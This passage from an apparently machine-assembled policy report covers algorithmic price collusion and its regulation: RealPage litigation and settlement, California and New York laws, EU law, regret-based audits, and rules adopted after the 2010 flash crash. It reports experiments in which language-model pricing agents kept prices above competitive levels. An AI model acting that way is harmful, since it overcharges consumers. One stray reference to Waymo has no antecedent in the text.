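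The mechanism works without punishment, as the market with two sellers and 100 shoppers shows. Suppose one seller sets its price for a week, while the other can respond at once and always picks the most profitable reply. If the slow seller charges 1.47, the fast one does the same, and each earns 22.3. But the slow seller knows that a low price would only draw a low reply, so its best choice is about 1.64, to which the fast seller replies with about 1.55. The slow seller then earns 23.7 and the fast one 29.5. Both prices are above the competitive level and the profit index is 0.38, close to GPT-5.2's, although neither seller has colluded or made a mistake.

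Brown and MacKay's result differs somewhat from the German one, in which margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software. Fuel stations and online pharmacies differ in many ways, and adopting software is not the same as repricing faster than a rival. Still, the comparison shows why an authority that finds high prices among software users has to consider explanations other than collusion.

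There are few other field data. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which markups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in many ways. Fish and colleagues also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. None of the experiments with language models tested those companies' systems.

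### What a competition authority can use

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues wrote in an article for competition specialists that algorithmic collusion is a real risk, but that its seriousness was still hard to assess. Later evidence has made the risk more concrete and helps authorities decide which markets to examine first, but it does not establish how serious the risk is.

| Feature to screen for | Evidence | Reason for caution |
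|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | The Q-learning index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.56 with four | Four Claude agents still reached 0.79 |
| Pricing software at every local rival | German margins rose only when both stations had it | The researchers inferred adoption |
| Rivals' prices visible to the software | Unequal data cut the price increase from 22% to 7% | Shoppers also benefit from visible prices |
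| Few entries and exits | Random entry and exit weakened punishment between Q-learning programs | The index was still not far below 0.60 |
| Rivals that reprice at different speeds | Brown and MacKay link this to higher prices | It can happen without collusion |

A shared AI provider is less informative, because Lee's results and those of *Institutional AI* suggest that using different providers offers little protection. Sharing one company's pricing service raises a separate question for the law on shared pricing software, because the service may also pool its customers' confidential data.

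Once a screen has flagged a market, the authority still has to find out why prices are high. It can hardly force a price cut in a live market to see how the programs respond, but Calvano and colleagues point out that it could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which was never possible with human managers. The test would have to include the rivals' programs, because a program's response to a price cut depends on which competitors it learned against. Testing a language-model agent would also require the firm's exact prompt, data and surrounding software.

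Such a test cannot establish the overcharge, which is the difference between what customers paid and what they would have paid under competition. Even if the authority knows that a product costs 1 to make and that both sellers charge 1.70, it must also know how readily customers switch between sellers, which μ describes, to calculate the overcharge. Calvano and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 0.5, and the competitive price varies greatly within that range.

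| μ | Competitive price | Overcharge at a price of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 1.80 | None, since the price is below the competitive level |

The same price could therefore be a serious overcharge or a bargain, and the authority cannot tell which from the simulated programs' behaviour. It has to estimate demand and costs from the actual market, or compare prices before and after the software arrived, as Assad and colleagues did.

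## Laws on shared pricing software

Competition law punishes agreements, not high prices as such, so an authority that can prove an overcharge may still have no case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement that restrains trade. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A practical reason is that a court can order firms to stop meeting to fix prices, but it can hardly order a firm to ignore the prices its rivals post in public.

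Suppose ten landlords set their rents using one vendor's program. Each has a contract with the vendor, and a court can ask whether those contracts amount to an agreement among the landlords. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub. If each landlord instead runs its own program, and the programs learn to answer price cuts with price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers did, the court has no hub or contract to examine. Recent American lawsuits and statutes deal almost entirely with shared vendors.

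### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its programs, AIRM and YieldStar, used data on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, taken directly from the software landlords use to manage their buildings. RealPage trained its models on this data, which competitors normally keep from each other, and used competitors' data again whenever the software calculated a rent for a particular building. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

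The complaint also alleged that some features favoured higher rents. The software used competitors' data to set a price floor and ceiling for each building, and it could recommend a rent above the ceiling but never one below the floor. In an invented example, the floor is $1,400, the ceiling is $2,000, and the model calculates a rent of $1,330 in a slow month and $2,100 in a busy one. The software recommends $1,400 and $2,100, which raises the average from $1,715 to $1,750 even though the landlord never asked for an increase.

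The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data, and that by adopting software designed to align prices, the landlords had also agreed to align them. This theory does not require landlords to have spoken to one another. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* summarises the department's view that businesses opted into collusion by adopting the tool. The plaintiffs also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, alleging that a rival vendor could not compete without collecting the same sensitive data.

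Landlords can argue that the software only recommended prices and that they were free to ignore it. The strength of that defense depends largely on how often they did. A federal judge let New Jersey's case proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords because the complaint alleged that all but one landlord had largely ceded their pricing decisions, according to Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*.

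Federal appeals courts disagree about how much the use of shared pricing software proves in antitrust cases. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. In 2026 the Third Circuit revived claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels, a decision that the law firm Crowell & Moring sees as deepening the split between the two courts.

### What the settlement forbids

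RealPage and the Justice Department settled on November 24, 2025, without an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement distinguishes between training the software's models and the later moment when the software calculates a rent.

The software may use only the landlord's own data and publicly available data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of records, the software may use data from a building with a different owner, but only if the landlord has no comparable building of its own and the data come from a different metropolitan area. This keeps the software usable for small landlords without letting neighbouring landlords set rents using the same private records.

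RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Lease data older than 16 months automatically meet the second condition, since only about 7% of US leases run longer than a year. RealPage's existing models must not distinguish between places smaller than a state, and its future models must not distinguish between any places within the country. The Justice Department chose these limits because it believed the harm occurred in local rental markets.

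The settlement also changes the floor and ceiling. In the example above, a landlord that lets the recommendation rise 5% above the ceiling must also let it fall 5% below the floor, and the software would show the $1,330. The landlord, not RealPage, sets the percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, call competitors to survey their rents, or discuss pricing strategies at its user meetings. A monitor checks compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

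The RealPage settlement still allows neighbouring landlords to use the same program, trained on old private data and supplied with current public rents. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the settlement "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "as good as any relief we would get", according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025). The criticism seems overstated, since the settlement removes the private data that the government's case mainly rested on. But it does not guarantee that landlords using the same software will compete. The case never reached trial, so the court did not determine how much the software had raised rents.

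A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement does not bind the states. Nine of them are still suing RealPage, and in October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss their case (Oregon Attorney General, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*). In the same month, another judge gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay renters $359.9 million. The companies deny breaking the law, and the renters' case against RealPage continues (Realtid, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*). A judge has cancelled the March 29, 2027, trial date for the District of Columbia's own lawsuit (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

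### California's AB 325

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to every industry. Its definition of a "common pricing algorithm", as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, has three parts:

- It is any methodology, including software.
- Two or more persons use it.
- It uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or a commercial term, such as the level of service or the quantity a firm supplies.

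The definition does not distinguish between private and public data, so a program that reads rivals' prices from their websites could qualify. Using such a program is not illegal in itself. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which California's older antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, arguably covered already. It also forbids using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the recommended price. The second prohibition is new because it does not require a conspiracy among competitors, but the section does not define "coerces". A vendor that cancels the contract of anyone who rejects its prices is probably coercing its customers, but a vendor that requires ten extra clicks to reject a price may not be.

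AB 325's most important change may be procedural, because it makes complaints harder to dismiss. A company sued for price fixing usually asks the court to dismiss the case before it has to hand over internal documents. At that point, the plaintiff often has little more than prices that moved together, and the company can argue that each seller acted alone. Under AB 325, a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible and need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Pillsbury explains that this lower standard covers all complaints under the Cartwright Act, not just those about algorithms. More plaintiffs will therefore get far enough to see how the software works, though they must still prove an agreement or coercion to win.

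A companion law, SB 763, introduced civil penalties for violating the Cartwright Act and raised the maximum criminal penalties, according to Paul Weiss's *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

An earlier draft of the California bill might have covered two sellers using separate but similar programs. The California Assembly's analysis of that draft describes algorithms that process "the same or substantially similar data" and perform the same or "a substantially similar" function. The final text instead requires two or more persons to use the same methodology. The bill's author narrowed it to avoid catching ordinary business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had opposed the bill.

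In one of the first official uses of the law, the California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight sent a letter to gasoline sellers in November 2025. The letter, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), set out the new rules and warned that they could affect the sellers' pricing practices, but did not accuse anyone of breaking them.

### New York's law and the First Amendment

New York's statute, section 340-b of the General Business Law, covers only residential rents but goes further within that market. Subsection 2 forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, including by running or licensing software that performs a "coordinating function". Under subsection 3, a landlord who sets a rent on the recommendation of such software, "knowingly or with reckless disregard", has made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlords never actually agreed with each other.

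The law also makes no exception for public data. Morgan Lewis warned in *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) that even a tool using publicly available past rents could violate it. RealPage sued on November 26, 2025, two days after its settlement with the Justice Department. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), it argued that the law restricts lawful advice and so violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. New York replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that a price recommendation is simply part of the hub-and-spoke arrangement (filing summarised in MLex, 2026).

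On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. She treated software's price recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), she objected that the provision targets software without distinguishing between tools that use public data and those that use private data. As she read it, a landlord could break the law by hiring a consultant to collect public rents, analyse them with software and suggest a price.

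The ruling is preliminary, and the judge called it a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). It is also narrow, because the injunction leaves subsection 2 in force and does not bind private plaintiffs. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that New York asked the court on October 14 to withdraw the injunction and that RealPage opposed the request two weeks later.

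New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, may be easier to defend because it focuses on competitors' non-public information and on parallel pricing. The act treats any information that is not available free of charge as non-public, and a vendor cannot avoid the law by mixing non-public data with public data. It exempts spreadsheets that use no AI and need a person to analyse them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects the same software to be legal in some states and restricted in others.

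### The European position

European law covers more than agreements. Article 101 of the EU's treaty also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly. Competitors can therefore break the law through a shared program without ever meeting.

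The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors extend this approach to pricing tools. A firm is responsible for the algorithm it uses, as it would be for an employee, and competitors that put sensitive data into a shared tool may be unlawfully exchanging information. But European law lets each firm adapt to the behaviour it observes in its rivals, so programs that learn to retaliate using only public prices pose much the same difficulty for European law as for American law.

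### Which simulated harms the laws reach

The table applies these rules to the pricing experiments and market studies described in the previous section.

| Harm | Do the new US laws reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning programs punish price cuts | Probably not | No shared vendor, and each program sees only posted prices |
| Rival sellers' agents run on the same language model | Unclear in California | The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but someone must also conspire or coerce |
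| Both fuel stations in a town adopt pricing software | Only if they conspire through a shared program, or someone coerces them | Assad and colleagues could not see which programs the stations used |
| A fast seller and a slow seller both charge more | No | Each acts alone |
| Agents drift above the monopoly price | No | They have neither an agreement nor a profit from one |

New York's subsection 3 may be an exception for rents. As the judge read it, it could cover a landlord whose own program collects public rents and recommends a price, even if no competitor uses that program. It would then apply to separate learning programs in the rental market, but the judge blocked it because of this breadth. A law limited to private data is more likely to survive in court, but it would not cover the simulated sellers, whose prices rose without any private data.

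The pricing experiments also give little evidence about RealPage, because none of them included a vendor that collects confidential data from competitors and sends back recommendations. Keppo and colleagues came closest, with two agents that kept prices higher when both had the same market data than when one had more. The RealPage settlement takes private data away from all landlords alike, which may leave them as evenly informed as before. That is a reason to watch rents after the settlement, but the experiment can't be used to forecast them because its agents were language models with no vendor between them.

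### Auditing what a program does

If no agreement exists, a regulator could examine the program's behaviour instead. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a statistical audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). For each price a seller charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price, given what its rivals charged at the time. Computer scientists call this shortfall regret. A seller passes if its regret is low, which means it was making good use of market conditions, and fails if it kept turning down profitable price cuts. The auditor does not need the rivals' programs or proof of intent.

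In the previous section's market with two sellers and 100 shoppers, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone when both charge the competitive price of 1.47, so their regret is zero. When both charge 1.78, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did in one example, each earns 32.3 but would have earned 35.5 by alone cutting its price to about 1.61, so the regret is 3.2 per period. It stays that high because the audit holds the rival's price fixed and so ignores the retaliation that would follow a cut, and a human cartel member would fail the audit for the same reason.

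However, the test detects missed price cuts, which can occur without collusion. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's work, a slow seller charged 1.64 because it knew that a fast rival would match any lower price, and the rival charged about 1.55. If the rival's price were fixed at 1.55, the slow seller could have earned about 25.4 instead of 23.7, so its regret is 1.7. Two sellers that collude at a price of 1.70 also have a regret of 1.7 each, so no pass mark can pass the slow seller and fail the colluders. The fast seller, which earns more than the slow one, has no regret and passes.

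The auditor must also know what sales would have been at prices the seller didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues make the seller responsible for providing this evidence. In practice, the seller's program can collect enough data to pass the audit by occasionally trying other prices. That seems reasonable for an online shop that changes prices every hour, but a landlord who signs 20 leases a year would need a long time to collect the data.

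### Certificates, speed limits and cartel tools

Certification would require testing programs before they reach the market. But a laboratory that tested each program briefly against a standard opponent might approve two programs that would later learn to keep prices high together. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs at first competed harder against new opponents, then learned to keep prices high again. A certificate would therefore have to forbid further learning or require repeated tests. For a language-model agent, it would also have to cover the prompt, which the owner can quickly rewrite.

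Limits on how fast prices may react would work well against some mechanisms that keep prices high and badly against others. If the fast seller had to set its price for a week, at the same time as the slow one, both prices would return to 1.47. Slower repricing would also make learning from scratch impractical, since 850,000 periods at one price a day would take over 2,300 years. But it would not make patient sellers compete. In the two-seller game at the start of the report, the high price held if each seller gave next period's profit at least half the weight of this period's. With interest at 5% a year, sellers would meet that condition unless each price lasted more than about 14 years. A language-model agent, which needs no long training, could keep prices high under any practical limit. The limits would also stop a shop from marking down ripe strawberries at closing time.

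Idowu and colleagues (2026) ask how the tools that authorities use against human cartels would apply to AI agents. One difficulty they discuss is that an agent has no fixed identity, because its owner can copy or modify it. Fining or banning the agent therefore achieves little, so the penalty has to fall on the owner. This again raises the question of fault, since an owner whose program learned to retaliate may have only told it to make a profit.

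### The case for leaving the law alone

Opponents of new rules can point out that existing law has already dealt with the main known case. The Justice Department sued RealPage under the Sherman Act of 1890, and renters won about $360 million in settlements without a law specific to algorithms. This is a good argument where competitors share a vendor. AB 325 mostly makes such cases easier to bring, and a judge has blocked the part of New York's law that would remove the need to prove an agreement.

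Pricing software also has benefits that a broad ban would eliminate. It can lower the rent of an apartment that would otherwise stand empty, and it lets a small landlord react to the market without hiring an analyst. False accusations do harm too. If a firm risks a penalty whenever its prices resemble a rival's, it may stop watching the market and miss the rival's price cuts.

None of this addresses separate programs that learn to keep prices high, which existing law does not cover. But nobody has yet shown how common this is outside simulations, so there is little basis for penalising firms whose programs fail an audit. A more modest start would be to let authorities demand pricing programs and price records. The RealPage settlement already gives the Justice Department a similar power over one company. Authorities could use the records to run Hartline and colleagues' test on real sellers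 and see how many innocent ones fail, and whether a usable pass mark exists, before any legislature writes one into law.

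## Automated trading after the 2010 flash crash

Financial regulators can already demand the kind of records that a competition authority would need to audit pricing programs. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Both used such records to explain the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. The crash led to some of the most detailed rules for competing automated agents.

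### Twenty minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official reconstruction is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The times and amounts below come from its summary, which appeared in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

| Eastern time | What happened |
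|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Waiting orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had just bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7% and waiting buy orders fall to $58 million |
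| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the first 75,000 contracts sold in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

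The 9% rule made the program sell more when high-frequency traders traded among themselves. These firms use software that buys and sells within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold much. Suppose ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900. If high-frequency traders also pass 10,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, the volume doubles and the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

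During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange then reopened with an auction. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

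The worst disruption in the share market came next. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price change so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers posted because they had to quote some price at all times. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50 (quoted in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

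### Rival accounts of the cause

The official account attributes the crash to the large sale, its interaction with other programs and traders' existing worries about Greek debt. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This defence is weak because the firm sold the contracts in 20 minutes, and much of the day's volume came from traders who aimed to hold positions only briefly.

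Kirilenko and colleagues used records from over 15,000 trading accounts to examine the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts by their behaviour on the three previous days, then compared how those accounts' holdings moved with prices before and during the crash. They found no significant change in this relationship while prices fell. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

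A 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues had put more blame on these traders, concluding that they made the crash worse but did not trigger it. The two findings are compatible, because a program that always sells once it holds a few thousand contracts does little harm when buyers are plentiful but adds to the selling pressure when they are scarce. Waymo's confirmation rule caused trouble in a similar way, because it stayed the same when conditions changed.

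In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market, where they were visible but unlikely to trade. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini on the day of the crash. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, and the court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

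Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed every order, not just completed trades, and found that large orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao's program also cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. They can't rule out that some programs saw the orders and withdrew. Sarao admitted to illegal conduct that day, but his admission doesn't show that the crash would not have happened without him.

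Aldrich and colleagues also question how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. As the crash developed, prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market with increasing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause may have helped to clear the backlog. But the evidence that the pause ended the crash, which is the best-known success of a circuit breaker, is partly that the recovery followed it.

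### Rules for traders, exchanges and records

Regulators acted before there was agreement about the cause. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The pause came only after the share had traded at an extreme price. A mechanism called limit up-limit down, which prevents such trades, later replaced the rule.

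Its price bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the percentage is 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others. If Accenture's reference price is $39.98, no exchange may execute a trade below

$$39.98 - 0.05 \times 39.98 = 37.98$$

or above $41.98. A one-cent trade is therefore impossible. If sellers are offering shares at $37.98 and nobody takes them, the share enters a "limit state". Should those offers still be there after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, as the LULD Plan explains. The bands then move with the market. If the five-minute average drops to $38, the lower band drops to $36.10. A share can still lose half its value in a day, but it can't do so in one trade.

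A separate set of halts stops the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two levels trigger a 15-minute halt, except late in the day, and the third stops trading for the rest of the day. The halts in place in 2010 had higher thresholds that the crash did not reach, but it would have reached the current 7% level.

In November 2010, the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires a broker's own systems to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Many trading firms reach exchanges through a broker's connection, and some brokers had let these customers send orders unchecked. The broker's systems must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and those whose price or size suggests an error.

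The EU regulates the trading program more directly. Its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, MiFID II, has applied since 2018, and a detailed regulation called RTS 6 requires firms with trading algorithms to test a program away from the live market, check that it would not contribute to disorderly trading, and release it with limits on what it may trade. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. An American advisory committee proposed something similar after the crash, which would have required firms to show how their algorithms would behave in volatile markets, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for trading algorithms in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020.

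Price bands and kill functions don't help investigators work out who did what, so in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail. This database follows every order in US shares and options from the customer to its execution or cancellation. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of a common standard so that investigators can put events on different exchanges in order. Most data arrive the next morning, too late to help stop a crash in progress.

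The table shows where each rule acts and what it could have done in 2010.

| Rule | Acts on | In the 2010 crash |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | Venue | Would have prevented the one-cent trades, but do not cover futures |
| Market-wide halt at 7% | Venue | Would have stopped trading in shares and index futures |
| Market access rule | Agent, through its broker | Does not cover futures, and each small order in the sale looked normal |
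| RTS 6 testing and kill function | Agent | A test might have exposed the missing price limit, and staff could have stopped the sale |
| Consolidated audit trail | Record | Would have sped up the investigation of share trading |

The two rows on futures are less alarming than they seem, because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which already had a complete record and its own automatic pause. But a test under RTS 6 would probably have missed the feedback between the sale and the high-frequency traders. If a firm tests its program on recorded data, the recorded volume does not rise when the program sells. To reproduce the feedback, the firm would need realistic copies of its competitors' programs, which the competitors have good reason to keep secret.

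### How the rules have performed

Checks on traders have reduced errors without eliminating them. On August 1, 2012, a year after brokers had to comply with the market access rule, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while handling 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

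The hardest test of the price bands came on August 24, 2015. Before the market opened, the main S&P 500 fund was more than 5% below its previous close and the E-mini had fallen to its own price limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Trading in individual securities then halted 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

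The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. But safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) delayed the opening of nearly half the shares these funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without current prices for the basket, traders had less reason to buy a falling fund. The safeguards that delayed openings thus helped to trigger another safeguard, trading halts in the funds. Delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though all the shares it held had opened on schedule. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt.

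The price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as during most of the day. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) ended this doubling and made the bands permanent, seven years after the commission approved them as a pilot.

The market-wide halts had stopped trading only once before 2020, in 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they stopped it four times in ten days. The first halt is triggered when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, which on March 12 meant a fall from about 2,741 points to 2,549.48. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites the NYSE as observing that on three of the four days, the market stabilised near the 7% threshold for most of the rest of the day.

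Halts can also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. An investor who needs cash today and sees the market down 6.5% has a reason to sell before trading halts at 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a model by Hui Chen of MIT and his co-authors in which the mere presence of a circuit breaker generally lowers prices.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and fell to the second within minutes. The authorities then suspended the system. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors had little time to sell after the first halt. The first two American thresholds are six points apart.

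The evidence from March 2020 is disputed. The Golub Center thought that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold for a halt. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because halts happen only on days when the selling does not slow down in time. WFE, the exchanges' international industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. WFE is not neutral, because its members operate the halts. The official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), was not neutral either, because exchanges carried it out at the SEC's request. A fair test would compare similar days with and without a halt, but there are too few of either.

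### A simulated Nasdaq and a randomised trial

Regulators wrote most of these rules after something had gone wrong. Nasdaq tried to anticipate problems in the late 1990s, when American exchanges were preparing to quote shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. It commissioned a simulation from the consulting firm BiosGroup, and Darley and Outkin describe the work in *A NASDAQ Market Simulation* (2007). Simulated investors traded a share whose changing true value they could each estimate only roughly. Simulated dealers quoted prices to them, some following simple rules and others learning from experience.

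The tick size is the smallest price step, so it sets a minimum for the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. The simulation suggested that smaller ticks could nevertheless widen spreads, because some dealers copied others' quotes and improved on them by one tick. To outbid a dealer offering $20 a share for 1,000 shares, a copying dealer has to pay an extra $62.50 if the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar, but only $10 if it is a cent. When ticks are small, dealers that work out a good price for themselves therefore lose trades to the copiers. If enough of them give up, prices become less accurate and the spread can widen.

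Nasdaq completed the change to cents in April 2001, and spreads narrowed substantially. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2005 that trading had become cheaper for small and large investors. It also found that fewer shares were available at the best price, and that large investors complained of traders who stepped ahead of their orders by a penny. The simulation therefore rightly drew attention to the copying, but the effect on spreads that it suggested did not occur. The simulation had little influence on the decision because the SEC had ordered the change and Nasdaq could only prepare for it.

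Comparing Nasdaq before and after 2001 doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller tick, because the dot-com boom was collapsing and electronic trading was spreading at the same time. When Congress later asked whether ticks had become too small for the shares of small companies, the SEC ran an experiment. From October 2016 to September 2018, it had exchanges quote the shares of about 1,200 randomly chosen small companies in steps of five cents, while a similar number stayed at one cent. Random selection made the two groups alike on average, so any lasting difference between them was probably due to the tick.

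The five-cent tick widened spreads and made small orders more expensive, although more shares were available at the best price. The SEC let the pilot end on schedule, and the companies' shares returned to one-cent ticks. Because the experiment used actual dealers, it needed no assumptions about how they think. It still might not reveal all the effects of changing the whole market, since traders who disliked the shares with five-cent ticks could move to others.

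A pilot suits a rule that affects ordinary trading every day and that the authority can easily reverse. It would be a poor way to test a rule for crashes, because crashes are rare and it would be unethical to cause one in half the market. Simulation is still useful for testing such rules, even if its predictions are uncertain. For example, Aldrich and colleagues simulated the flash crash and found that the risk of another depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take liquidity to slower investors who trade on a share's value.

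### Why regulators could govern this market

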